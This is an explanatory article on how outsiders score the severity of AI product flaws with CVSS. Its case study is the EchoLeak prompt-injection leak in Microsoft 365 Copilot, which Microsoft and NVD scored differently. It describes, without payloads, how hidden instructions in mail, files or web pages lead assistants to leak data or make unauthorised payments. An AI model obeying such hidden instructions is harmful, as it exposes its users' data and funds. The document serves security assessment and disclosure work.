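# Scoring the severity of AI flaws and risks from outside the developer

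## What a severity score is and what an outside scorer can see

A severity score is a number or grade for how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited a flaw in a computer system. Security teams use these scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The best-known scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns a set of graded answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Companies and public databases now apply it to AI products as well as ordinary software. The person scoring a flaw often did not build the product and cannot look inside it.

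In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, to reveal confidential data. The user did not have to click on anything, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). A researcher who finds such a flaw has to tell the vendor how serious it is, but can judge this only in part from outside. The researcher has seen data come out, while only Microsoft and its customers know how much the assistant can reach at other companies and which filters failed.

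Microsoft repaired the service and on 11 June 2025 published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. GCVE (2025), an online database of vulnerability records, reproduces the full public entry, which includes two scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (High). They agreed on six of the eight answers that determine the score: the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no account, needs no help from the victim, seriously exposes confidential data and does not take the service down. But Microsoft also judged that the damage reaches past the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, and NVD's analysts disagreed on both points. Settling them seems to require knowing how Copilot is built.

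The disagreement also reached customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from a commercial monitoring service, lists 7.5.

### Severity, risk and kinds of flaw

Severity covers the consequences of a flaw if someone uses it. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of harm in a given setting. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The Copilot flaw's severity score of 9.3 was close to the top of the scale, but the remaining risk to customers was probably close to nothing by the time the public first read the score. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had already fixed the service, customers had nothing to do, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

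The 9.3 and the 7.5 are base scores, the part of a CVSS score meant to hold for a flaw everywhere and at all times. Under the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the scorer rates characteristics that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where the product runs. The list of answers behind a score is its vector. Microsoft's vector for the Copilot flaw also had three answers that can change over time and don't affect the base score: nobody had shown a working exploit, an official fix existed, and the vendor had confirmed the report.

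An environmental score is the base score adjusted for one organisation's setting, assets and protections. If one firm's assistant reads payroll and legal files and another's reads only published brochures, the two firms start from the same base score but should end up with different environmental scores. The security company Rapid7 (2023) pointed out when CVSS version 4.0 appeared that only the organisation using the product can supply the environmental part of the score.

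Two kinds of attack on AI systems come up constantly in scoring. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model's safeguards fail, and the attacker is the person typing it. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The user is usually the victim. The Copilot leak, which Microsoft described as "AI command injection", is an example of prompt injection.

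Some of these flaws don't fit the official definition of a vulnerability. The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, requires a weakness that someone can exploit and that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A data leak meets this definition, but a jailbreak that gets a model to write something dangerous may not, because it can leave all three intact. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The developer or the deployer (the organisation that runs the model inside its own product or workflow) writes down that intent and scope, so if the documentation is thin, an outsider may be unable to show that a flaw exists, let alone that it is severe.

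### Who gives the score

A CVE record is the public entry that gives a known vulnerability its identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are authorized to issue these records and can attach a severity score to them. Many CNAs supply the affected products, and the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* gives each CNA the first opportunity to assign identifiers within its own scope. Microsoft was the CNA for the Copilot flaw, so the company that built the product also wrote the record and chose the first score. Microsoft has the best view of the facts, but it also has an interest in how the score looks. Its score was the higher of the two, which shows that vendors do not always score low.

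If no other CNA is responsible for a flaw, an outsider can request an identifier from MITRE, the US non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort. MITRE requires the requester to name what the flaw affects, categorize the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. A flaw can therefore get an identifier before anyone has assessed its severity.

NVD, which the US standards agency NIST runs, has long added its own scores to CVE records. Its analysts are outside scorers, meaning they rate a flaw without access to the developer's weights, code, training data, safeguards or logs. They work from the record, its references and other public information, and they supply only base scores. If a vendor withholds details, they assume the worst, so a vulnerability published with no details gets 10.0, as NVD explains. The rule is cautious, but readers can't tell from a 10.0 alone whether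 the flaw is that severe or the vendor gave no details. Since April 2026 NVD no longer routinely adds a score where the CNA has given one, as NIST (2026) announced, so disagreements like the one over Copilot should come to light less often.

Bug-bounty staff, who read incoming reports and set rewards, fall in between. Those employed by the vendor can ask an engineer, but those at an outside platform may have only the report and the programme's rules. The rules also limit what they rate. For example, Cattell and colleagues noted that OpenAI's programme on the Bugcrowd platform dealt with flaws in infrastructure.

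Governments mostly read the same public record as everyone else. For the Copilot flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could be automated and that the technical impact was total, but it gave no numerical score. At the DEF CON conference in 2026, a CISA official, Cerkovnik, said that even the vulnerabilities that matter do not matter equally to every organisation (Cybersecurity Dive, *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*). Customers know their own exposure but depend on others for nearly all information about the flaw. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable complained that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but an organisation still needs to know whether attackers are using it and whether they can reach it in the organisation's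 own systems.

AI companies are also outsiders when their models find flaws in other people's software, which they now do in large numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which these companies may issue records for the flaws they find, except in products whose supplier is itself a CNA. They have to validate severity only "where practical", and the programme wants them to work out how exposed real installations are likely to be and what other protections users have. Researchers who examine the AI companies' own products lack these same facts.

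### Which facts each party can see

The table below assumes a common arrangement in which the developer hosts a closed model and a separate deployer builds it into a product. Contracts differ, and both columns apply to a company that does both jobs.

| Fact a score may need | From queries alone | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected component | A guess from behaviour | Yes for its own code, no for the model | Yes for the model, no for the deployer's code |
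| Privileges an attacker needs | Yes, for the kinds of account the scorer can open | Yes | Only for its own service |
| Connected tools and data | Only what turns up in answers | Yes | In part, from traffic to the model |
| Active safeguards | The effect, seldom the cause | Its own filters | Safeguards in and around the model |
| Model's abilities without safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Number of deployments | No | Its own | Its direct customers |
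| Exact model version | Seldom | The version name | Yes |
| Earlier use of the flaw | No | In its own logs | In its own logs |

No single party has all the information needed to judge severity. A developer who knows everything about the model may not know that a hospital has connected it to patient files, and the hospital cannot tell how many other products have the same weakness.

Safeguards are hard for an outsider to assess because a refusal looks much the same whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped the answer. If an attack gets through, the tester knows that the protection failed at that moment, but not whether a second layer would have caught the next step or whether staff would have closed the account within the hour.

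For jailbreaks, the hardest row to fill in is the one on abilities without safeguards. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are bypassed. If the model could never have given useful help with the harmful task, an alarming transcript may mean little. Checking this requires the unsafeguarded model (the same model with its refusals and filters removed or switched off), which normally only the developer and a few selected testers have.

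### Why AI widens the gap

Part of this trouble affects any hosted web service, because outsiders have to score its flaws without seeing the code. Cattell and colleagues observed that CVE records for hosted services existed but were rare in 2024. When customers install the software themselves, an outsider can at least keep a copy of the faulty version and take it apart. Most AI products are hosted, so they share this problem, and several properties of the models add to it.

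The outputs of machine-learning models vary from run to run. An ordinary software flaw is either exploitable under given conditions or not. According to Cattell and colleagues, machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and a report about them has to meet some standard of statistical validity. In their example, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the vendor, but a report of a repeatable way around the filter is useful. Some outputs, however, are so bad that even one is a serious matter.

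Small samples make this worse. Suppose a researcher sends the same prompt twenty times and the assistant leaks data once. If the attempts are independent and the system does not change between them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.1 per cent to about 25 per cent. Where the true rate falls in that range may not matter to an attacker who can retry all day, but it matters a great deal if the attack allows only one attempt, so the scorer has to decide which kind of attack this is. The vendor has far more data and can reject a sound report by saying that the system is performing within its normal error rate, which the outsider cannot check.

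Models also change without notice. Users often cannot see which version they are using, the developer may retrain continually, and a problem no longer reproduces after a fix. The Copilot record has a dash in place of a version number and a tag for services that exist only on the vendor's side. A base score is supposed to rest on characteristics that stay constant over time, but the system this one describes is gone, so nobody outside Microsoft can rerun the attack to check whether 9.3 or 7.5 was more accurate.

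CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in the early 2020s that flaws are harder to locate in machine learning than in ordinary software because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. It expected repairs to be partial and costly, and warned that a flaw might exist for one user and not another when the system adapts to each of them. Prompt injection, for example, can't be located in a faulty line of code. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the entry for prompt injection in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, traces the problem to the way language models treat all instructions as legitimate, often with no way to identify malicious ones. The classification of the Copilot flaw has also varied. INCIBE's entry, last modified in August 2025, lists it as command injection, Microsoft's record now uses a broader category, and neither uses the category for prompt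 injection.

Ordinary methods still work when the fault lies in the product around the model. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the CVE Program's working group on AI took the view that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. With a leak like Copilot's, for example, an engineer can change what the assistant may read and where it may send information. Ordinary methods help much less with jailbreaks, where the model's own behaviour is at fault.

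Secrecy makes outside scoring harder still. With conventional software, a company can share the few lines of code that matter and keep the rest private. In *Position*, a paper with data up to June 2025, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue that it is hard to share or reproduce an AI flaw without disclosing the model or its data, which owners guard as intellectual property. They also note that many attacks are not specific to one model. A method that works on one product may also work on competing products, so a scorer who has tested only one cannot tell how far the problem extends.

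### When a score can support a ranking

An outside score is still useful to the vendor who receives it. A researcher who reports a leak and calls it severe alerts the vendor, who can fill in what is missing. Ranking flaws across products requires more. Different scorers would have to give the same flaw roughly the same score (agreement), and equal scores would have to mean equal seriousness across scorers, products and dates (calibration). For example, if another company's assistant had a flaw scored 8.2, the Copilot leak would rank above it on Microsoft's score but below it on NVD's. The question for closed AI systems is when outside scores come close enough to agreement and calibration to make a ranking defensible.

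## How a base score is calculated and which facts it needs

Microsoft and NVD used the same public formula for the Copilot flaw, so the gap between 9.3 and 7.5 comes entirely from their different inputs. In CVSS version 3.1, the scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions, called metrics. Four concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three concern the damage. The eighth, Scope, is about whether the damage crosses a security boundary. The answer for Scope determines which version of the formula applies, and every other answer stands for a fixed number.

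The numbers below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*. The last column assumes a hosted AI assistant and a scorer who can only send it queries.

| Metric | Possible answers | Can queries settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Usually |
| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | In part |
| Privileges Required | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if Scope is Changed, Low is 0.68 and High is 0.5) | Usually |
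| User Interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | Often |
| Scope | Unchanged, Changed | No |
| Confidentiality | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Only a minimum |
| Integrity | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Only a minimum |
| Availability | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Only a minimum, at the risk of an outage |

### How easy the attack is

Attack Vector depends on how close the attacker has to get. For an assistant on the web it is Network, which anyone who can reach the assistant can confirm. Software on a laptop is harder to score. In the user guide to version 3.1, FIRST (2019) tells scorers to rate a flaw in the way a program reads documents as Local, however the document arrived. A flaw that lets hidden instructions in a file affect an assistant would therefore seem to be Local if the assistant reads the file on the laptop, but Network if the laptop sends the file to a hosted service, so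 the scorer has to know where the processing happens. Rating the Copilot flaw as Local would have lowered NVD's score from 7.5 to 6.2.

Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An assistant that leaks data in one attempt out of twenty doesn't fit either description well. FIRST doesn't specify what success rate counts as repeatable, so two scorers can agree on the rate and still choose different values. Choosing High instead of Low would have lowered NVD's score from 7.5 to 5.9 and Microsoft's from 9.3 to 7.5.

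FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the product's default defences, such as built-in firewalls and rate limits. Defences that one customer has added belong in the environmental score, not the base score. This distinction is hard for an outsider to apply, because they often can't tell a filter that comes with the product from one that only this customer installed.

Privileges Required measures how much access the attacker needs before the attack. In prompt injection, the attacker often needs only a way to put text where the assistant will read it. If the assistant reads incoming email, anyone can do that. If it reads only a company's shared folders, the attacker probably needs an account there. A researcher can check what one installation reads but may not know how other customers have set up theirs.

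User Interaction is Required if someone other than the attacker has to do something before the attack can work. For an AI assistant, this can depend on what triggers it to read a message. An assistant that opens a message only when its user asks for a summary arguably requires interaction, while one that processes every new message automatically does not. A researcher with a test account can often tell how the assistant behaves. If Microsoft and NVD had chosen Required for Copilot, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5.

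### How far the damage goes

Scope is Changed if a flaw in a component under one security authority affects a component under another. A security authority is FIRST's term for a mechanism, such as an application or an operating system, that controls who may use which resources. Supporting parts are an exception. For example, a database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if the database has its own access controls.

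FIRST's user guide applies this rule to web applications. A flaw in a web application that affects its users' browsers changes Scope, because a browser is under a different authority. An attack that goes through a web application to its database usually does not, assuming the two share credentials. Outsiders cannot see these credentials, and two AI assistants could respond identically to every query but differ in Scope if one reads from a private database and the other from a company-wide file service with its own permissions.

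The Confidentiality impact is High if everything in the affected component leaks, or if the part that leaks is sensitive enough to cause direct, serious harm. It is Low if the attacker gets some restricted information but can't choose what, or can get only a limited amount. A researcher who tests with harmless files in a trial account learns that data can leak, but the damage from the same leak at a bank would depend on what the bank's assistant can read.

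Integrity is similar but concerns altered data. If the researcher gets the assistant to change a test file, that proves writing is possible, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because other customers may have connected tools that can write. Availability concerns the service, not the data. In FIRST's example, an attacker deletes web pages from a server that keeps running, which counts only as a loss of integrity. By the same logic, tricking an assistant into deleting documents is an integrity problem. An outsider can't test whether an attack would take a hosted assistant down without risking taking it down for everyone.

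For all three kinds of damage, the scorer counts only what the attacker gains. An employee who gets an assistant to reveal a file she could have opened anyway has gained nothing. The scorer therefore needs to know what the attacker could already do. In a company, that depends on permissions an outsider has never seen.

### From answers to a number

The specification first combines the three damage answers into an impact sub-score (ISS), then calculates impact and exploitability separately. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has the same formulas. Below, C, I and A stand for the numbers assigned to the three damage answers, and AV, AC, PR and UI for those assigned to the four answers on how easy the attack is.

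```
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact
  Scope Unchanged:  6.42 × ISS
  Scope Changed:    (ISS − 0.029) × 7.52 − (ISS − 0.02)^15 × 3.25

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score
  Impact of 0 or less:  0
  Scope Unchanged:      Roundup(min[Impact + Exploitability, 10])
  Scope Changed:        Roundup(min[1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10])
```

Roundup goes up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

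Take a data leak by prompt injection. The attacker works over a network, the attack is simple, and it needs no account and no help from the victim (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N in the shorthand of a vector). Scope is Changed, the loss of confidentiality is High, the loss of integrity is Low, and the service stays up (S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N). The calculation runs as follows:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85          = 3.887
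ISS            = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1)                     = 0.6568
Impact         = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15          = 4.717
Base score     = Roundup(1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887))
               = Roundup(9.293)                            = 9.3
```

If Scope is Unchanged and the attacker cannot alter anything, exploitability stays at 3.887 because the four answers used to calculate it are the same. ISS falls to 0.56, and impact falls to 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The sum of exploitability and impact is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

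These two sets of answers are the ones Microsoft and NVD gave for the Copilot flaw. The record, as GCVE reproduces it, lists exploitability as 3.9 for both and impact as 4.7 for Microsoft and 3.6 for NVD. Changing one disputed answer at a time shows how much each contributes:

| | Integrity None | Integrity Low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

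Scope affects the score more than integrity does here, but the flaw is rated Critical (9.0 or above) only if Microsoft is right about both. Otherwise it stays High (7.0 to 8.9).

A jailbreak that leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact gets a base score of 0.0, no matter what the model wrote. All three damage answers are None, which makes the impact zero or slightly negative, and the formula then sets the base score to 0.0.

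The constants in the formula look more exact than they are. According to FIRST, its working group assigned answers and a severity label to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its output matched the labels. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5. In FIRST's own example, a combination that the experts expected to be High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Both Copilot scores fall in that range, so the experts might have put both vectors in the same severity group even though their labels differ. NIST (2022) later tested how well the equation captures the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, but this was a test against opinion rather than recorded harm.

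Different flaws can also get the same score. The eight questions allow 2,592 combinations of answers, but there are only 101 possible scores. Microsoft's vector with Attack Complexity raised to High gives 7.5, the same as NVD's vector, although the first describes a difficult attack with wider damage and the second an easy attack with narrower damage. Comparing vectors is therefore more informative than comparing scores. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares vectors by listing Microsoft's answers next to NVD's for each flaw.

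### Which facts decide between 9.3 and 7.5

The public description of the Copilot flaw is a single sentence stating that AI command injection lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Neither scorer explains its answers in the record, so readers can only work out which facts would support each answer.

Scope depends on whether Copilot and the data it exposed are under the same security authority. Field Effect, a security company, reported that an attacker could extract chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. SharePoint also serves people who never use Copilot, so it is not simply a part of Copilot, as a private database would be. This favours Microsoft's answer. NVD's answer makes sense if one Microsoft permission system governs both Copilot and the files. To choose between them, a scorer would have to know whether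 Copilot reads files with the user's credentials or its own, and which component decides what it may read. Microsoft's engineers know this, but a researcher who only sees a confidential sentence appear in an answer does not.

The finders called the attack EchoLeak and put it in a new class, "LLM Scope Violation", in which a language model leaks privileged internal data without the user intending it. The class name is easy to confuse with Scope in CVSS, but that is a different idea, so a flaw can be an LLM Scope Violation while its CVSS Scope is Unchanged.

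Microsoft's integrity score is harder to explain, because the description mentions only disclosure. Microsoft may have known that Copilot could write somewhere, such as to a draft or a saved conversation. It may also have reasoned that hidden instructions corrupt the assistant's own answer. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and an answer steered by an attacker is not trustworthy. But on that reading almost every prompt injection would count as at least a Low loss of integrity, and NVD did not score this one that way. Inside knowledge would settle whether Copilot could write anything, but whether a corrupted answer counts as altered data depends on how one reads the metric.

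Two more Copilot leaks from August 2025, both titled as information disclosure flaws in Copilot's Business Chat, suggest that the disagreement was not a one-off. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), a security company's listing of one of them, has a headline score of 7.5 and a vector with the same base answers NVD gave for EchoLeak. However, the individual answers printed below include Low for both confidentiality and integrity, and those give 6.5, which is also the score in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), which lists the other leak, has the same headline score and vector, but the answers below give 8.2.

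The most likely explanation is that each listing mixes scores from two scorers. If so, one gave all three Copilot leaks 7.5, while the other gave them scores from 6.5 to 9.3, with EchoLeak well ahead. Someone who knows only that each flaw discloses information has little reason to score the three differently.

### What version 4.0 changes

The current version of the standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), drops Scope. The scorer instead rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for any subsequent systems, which are harmed as a result. The rating for subsequent systems can also cover human safety, which version 3.1 leaves out of the base score.

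A scorer rating the Copilot flaw would have to state separately what leaked from Copilot itself and what leaked from the file services behind it. Microsoft and NVD might still have disagreed, but readers would have seen where each thought the loss occurred. The scorer would still need to know where Copilot ends and the next system begins, which they can't learn from queries.

Several of the other changes bear on AI products:

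- Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting past security measures. FIRST explicitly excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes.
- A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise from how the system happens to run. One of FIRST's examples is an attack that may need several tries because its success depends on timing. Randomness in a model's output seems to belong here, though FIRST doesn't mention it.
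- User Interaction has three answers instead of two. Passive covers involuntary actions, such as viewing a web page that someone has tampered with, and Active covers deliberate ones. An assistant that reads a poisoned page while doing an ordinary task for its user would probably count as Passive.
- An account that anyone can open for themselves generally does not count as a required privilege. This would matter for AI services with free sign-up, where a scorer using version 3.1 could reasonably answer Low.

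Version 4.0 also calculates the score differently. FIRST described the version 3.1 formula as an approximation to a table of all possible combinations ranked by severity. Version 4.0 uses a table directly. Experts ranked groups of similar vectors from least to most severe, and a vector's score depends mainly on its group. Debian's *CVSS::v4*, a program that calculates these scores, sorts the answers into six sets, combines the results into a "macro vector" and uses a lookup table. Nobody can retrace such a score by multiplying weights, as in the example above. It is also harder to tell in advance how much a wrong answer would change the score, since it may or may not move the vector into another group.

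GCVE's copy of the record has only version 3.1 scores, so the case can't show whether version 4.0 would have brought the two Copilot scores closer together or pushed them further apart.

### The reasonable worst case when the design is unknown

Version 4.0 keeps the rule that a base score assumes the reasonable worst case. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores more bluntly as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity". But FIRST also tells scorers to limit the impact to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. A vendor can follow both instructions because it knows how customers can set the product up and can work out which setup is worst. The instructions can conflict for an outsider, who may not be confident about the worst case.

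An example in the user guide shows how FIRST resolves this for ordinary software. A web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a simple request. An attacker with that password might take over the machine, but the scorer doesn't know whether there is anywhere to log in with it. FIRST tells the scorer to count only the loss of confidentiality. The resulting vector is the same as NVD's for the Copilot flaw, and the score is 7.5. NVD's answers match the public description in the same way, since they cover only disclosure.

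This approach is sensible for a single flaw, but it makes outside scores depend on how much the vendor publishes. NVD gives 10.0 to a flaw with no published details, while one sentence about disclosure was enough to bring the Copilot flaw down to 7.5. A vendor could therefore get a lower outside score by describing the damage briefly and narrowly and leaving out anything that suggests it spreads. Microsoft clearly wasn't doing that, since its own score was higher than its description supports.

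Scorers also need inside knowledge to judge what is "reasonable". If an attack works only when the product is set up in a certain way, the scorer should assume that setup unless it is unreasonable. FIRST counts a setup as unreasonable if someone has deliberately made the product vulnerable, for instance by turning off security features, or has gone against the vendor's documented guidance. Suppose a company lets its AI assistant send money without anyone's approval. If the vendor advises against this in its manual, the scorer should ignore that setup. If the vendor recommends it or doesn't mention it, a flaw that lets an attacker send payments could deserve a High for integrity. An outsider without the manual has to guess, and many AI products are too new for people to agree on what a normal setup looks like.

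FIRST gives little guidance on scoring a product whose design the scorer doesn't know, probably because it expects base scores to come from the organisation that maintains the product or from someone working on its behalf. It requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see how the score was derived. But the vector records only the scorer's answers, not the evidence for them, so "Scope Unchanged" looks the same whether the scorer has studied the architecture or had no evidence of a wider effect.

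Version 3.1 has one optional metric for doubt, Report Confidence, which adjusts the base score afterwards. Scorers choose "Reasonable" when researchers are not fully sure of the cause or cannot see the source code to confirm it. That answer multiplies the score by 0.96, which would lower NVD's 7.5 to 7.2. Missing information therefore lowers the score slightly under this metric but raises it to the maximum under NVD's rule for undisclosed details. Readers cannot tell from either score which of the eight answers the scorer had to guess.

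## How deployment changes the score

An organisation that uses a product can correct some of those guesses with the environmental metrics of CVSS. It can replace the published answers with answers for its own installation and state how much each kind of damage would hurt it. NVD offers a calculator for this.

### Security requirements and modified base metrics

The three security requirements cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. A requirement is High if losing that property would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or for people connected with it, such as employees and customers. It is Medium if the effect would be serious and Low if it would be limited. In version 3.1, High multiplies the number for that kind of damage by 1.5, Medium (the default) leaves it unchanged, and Low multiplies it by 0.5.

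With the modified base metrics, a scorer answers the eight base questions again for one installation. FIRST gives the example of a service that normally runs with administrator privileges, so an attacker who takes it over does High damage of all three kinds. A customer who runs the same service with reduced privileges can change all three answers to Low. The adjustment can also raise a score, for instance if a customer's installation lets everyone use a function that normally requires high privileges.

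The environmental formula resembles the base formula, with the requirements (CR, IR, AR) multiplying the modified damage answers (MC, MI, MA). With Scope Unchanged and no temporal adjustments, it is:

```
MISS  = min[1 − (1 − CR × MC) × (1 − IR × MI) × (1 − AR × MA), 0.915]
Score = Roundup(min[6.42 × MISS + Modified exploitability, 10])
```

NVD's vector for the Copilot flaw has an exploitability of 3.887 and only one kind of damage, a High loss of confidentiality (0.56). Changing nothing except the confidentiality requirement gives:

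```
Low:     6.42 × (0.5 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 5.685, rounded up to 5.7
Medium:  6.42 × (1.0 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5
High:    6.42 × (1.5 × 0.56) + 3.887 = 9.280, rounded up to 9.3
```

The flaw is therefore Medium for one customer and Critical for another, although the model and the attack are identical. The two customers are 3.6 points apart, twice the gap between NVD and Microsoft. (That the top score equals Microsoft's base score is a coincidence.)

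The choice of base vector still matters after the adjustment. With Microsoft's vector, the same change in requirement raises the score from 7.6 to 10.0. A customer with a low requirement who uses Microsoft's vector would score the flaw slightly higher than a customer with an ordinary requirement who uses NVD's.

Security requirements affect the scores of data leaks unusually strongly because a leak harms only confidentiality. By contrast, a flaw that let an attacker read everything, alter everything and shut the service down would have a base score of 9.8. A Low confidentiality requirement would reduce that only to 9.5, and a High one would not raise it, because the damage is already at the formula's maximum.

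### One model in three deployments

Suppose a model tends to follow instructions hidden in text it reads. Its developer assumes that private data could leak and publishes the vector that scores 7.5. Three organisations build products on the model: a museum has a public chatbot that answers from its website, a law firm has an assistant that reads company mail, and a manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them.

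The museum's chatbot has no private data to leak, so the museum sets the Modified Confidentiality metric to None, which lowers the score to 0.0. If it only set its confidentiality requirement to Low, the score would be 5.7 for a leak that cannot happen.

At the law firm, Confidentiality stays High. Leaking clients' letters could ruin the firm, so the Confidentiality Requirement is also High, and the score is 9.3. If the firm allowed the assistant to read mail only from its own staff, an attacker would need an employee's account. Privileges Required would then change from None to Low, and the score would fall to 8.3.

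For the manufacturer, the invoices reveal little, so Confidentiality is Low. The greater danger is that an attacker redirects money. CVSS has no metric for theft, but a payment the company never intended is an unauthorised change to its accounts, so Integrity and the Integrity Requirement are both arguably High. The score is then 9.6. If an employee had to approve each payment, User Interaction would become Required and the score would be 8.5. If payments needed no approval but had a low spending limit, Integrity could instead fall to Low, for a score of 7.0.

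| Deployment | Damage answers | Requirement raised to High | Score | With one added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | None | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mail assistant | Confidentiality High | Confidentiality | 9.3 | 8.3 (staff mail only) |
| Payment agent | Confidentiality Low, Integrity High | Integrity | 9.6 | 8.5 (approval) or 7.0 (spending limit) |

The developer's base score of 7.5 fits none of the three deployments. It indicates that the flaw could be serious somewhere, which is all a base score is meant to do, but it doesn't show that the flaw is urgent for the manufacturer and not for the museum.

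The 0.3-point difference between the law firm's and the manufacturer's scores means very little. FIRST excludes monetary losses from CVSS, so once Integrity and the Integrity Requirement are both High, an agent that can spend ten thousand dollars gets the same score as one that can spend ten million.

### Facts that only the deployer has

To calculate these scores, someone has to know what the model can read, which credentials it uses, what it can do without approval and which extra filters the organisation has installed. A researcher could learn some of this by trying the attack on the law firm's live assistant, but that would mean breaking into the firm's system.

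An outside researcher cannot determine the security requirements, even in principle. Whether a leak would be "serious" or "catastrophic" depends on the deploying firm's contracts, clients and finances, and ultimately its managers have to decide. The researcher would also have to repeat the assessment for every organisation that uses the model, without a list of them.

A researcher can still write a conditional report, which might rate Confidentiality as High if the assistant can open restricted mail, and Integrity as High if it can make payments without approval. Each deployer can then look up its own case. Such a report seems more useful than a single score based on a guess about a typical customer.

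Deployers can also get their own scores wrong. They may not realise how many old files an assistant can open, and they may prefer a lower score if a high one would force them to take a popular product offline. FIRST notes that organisations typically publish only base metrics, so outsiders can seldom check deployers' scores. Environmental scores can help an organisation decide what to fix first, but they give outsiders little basis for comparing organisations.

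### Harm that the damage metrics leave out

If hidden text could make the museum's chatbot insult visiting schoolchildren, the museum would want to know, but the score would still be 0.0.

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, proposes scoring safety findings separately from security findings. She writes for Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and her article ends by inviting readers to arrange a call about its scoring service. If a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order, that is a security finding and CVSS can score it. If a model produces hateful language on demand, that is a safety finding, and CVSS has nothing to measure because no data has leaked and no tool has malfunctioned. CVSS version 4.0 includes a safety metric, but it covers only predictable injury to people from a technical vulnerability.

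In Barlow's example, hateful language in marketing for a children's book does far more damage than the same words on an internal page. She also argues that the same flaw, with the same CVSS score, could have very different consequences for a bank and an entertainment app. Intigriti therefore draws up a severity table with each customer, based on the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's own worst case. Under this approach, a crude jailbreak with a bad result earns more than an ingenious one whose output the customer doesn't care about.

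Barlow offers hypothetical examples and no data, so the article doesn't establish that these tables make scoring more consistent. The examples do support the narrower point that a finder can't grade such output without knowing who will see it. A table like this could help one programme's staff agree with each other, but it would make programmes harder to compare, since each customer would define "Critical" differently.

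Barlow's method also works better for embarrassment than for some other harms. If a jailbreak gets a model to give real help with a weapon, the victims may have no connection to the company that deployed it. A table built from that company's worst cases could underrate the harm to everyone else.

### Whether a model should have its own CVE record

Severity depends so much on the deployment that one could conclude CVE records should name the deployed product and never the model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for this. A framework here is the software that loads and runs a model. NVIDIA sorts most proposed CVE records for models into three groups: faults in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data. Records for the first group can name the faulty software. For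 the second, NVIDIA prefers supply-chain safeguards. It doesn't count the third as vulnerabilities, because the model is working as trained and the application should have restricted access or caught the malicious input.

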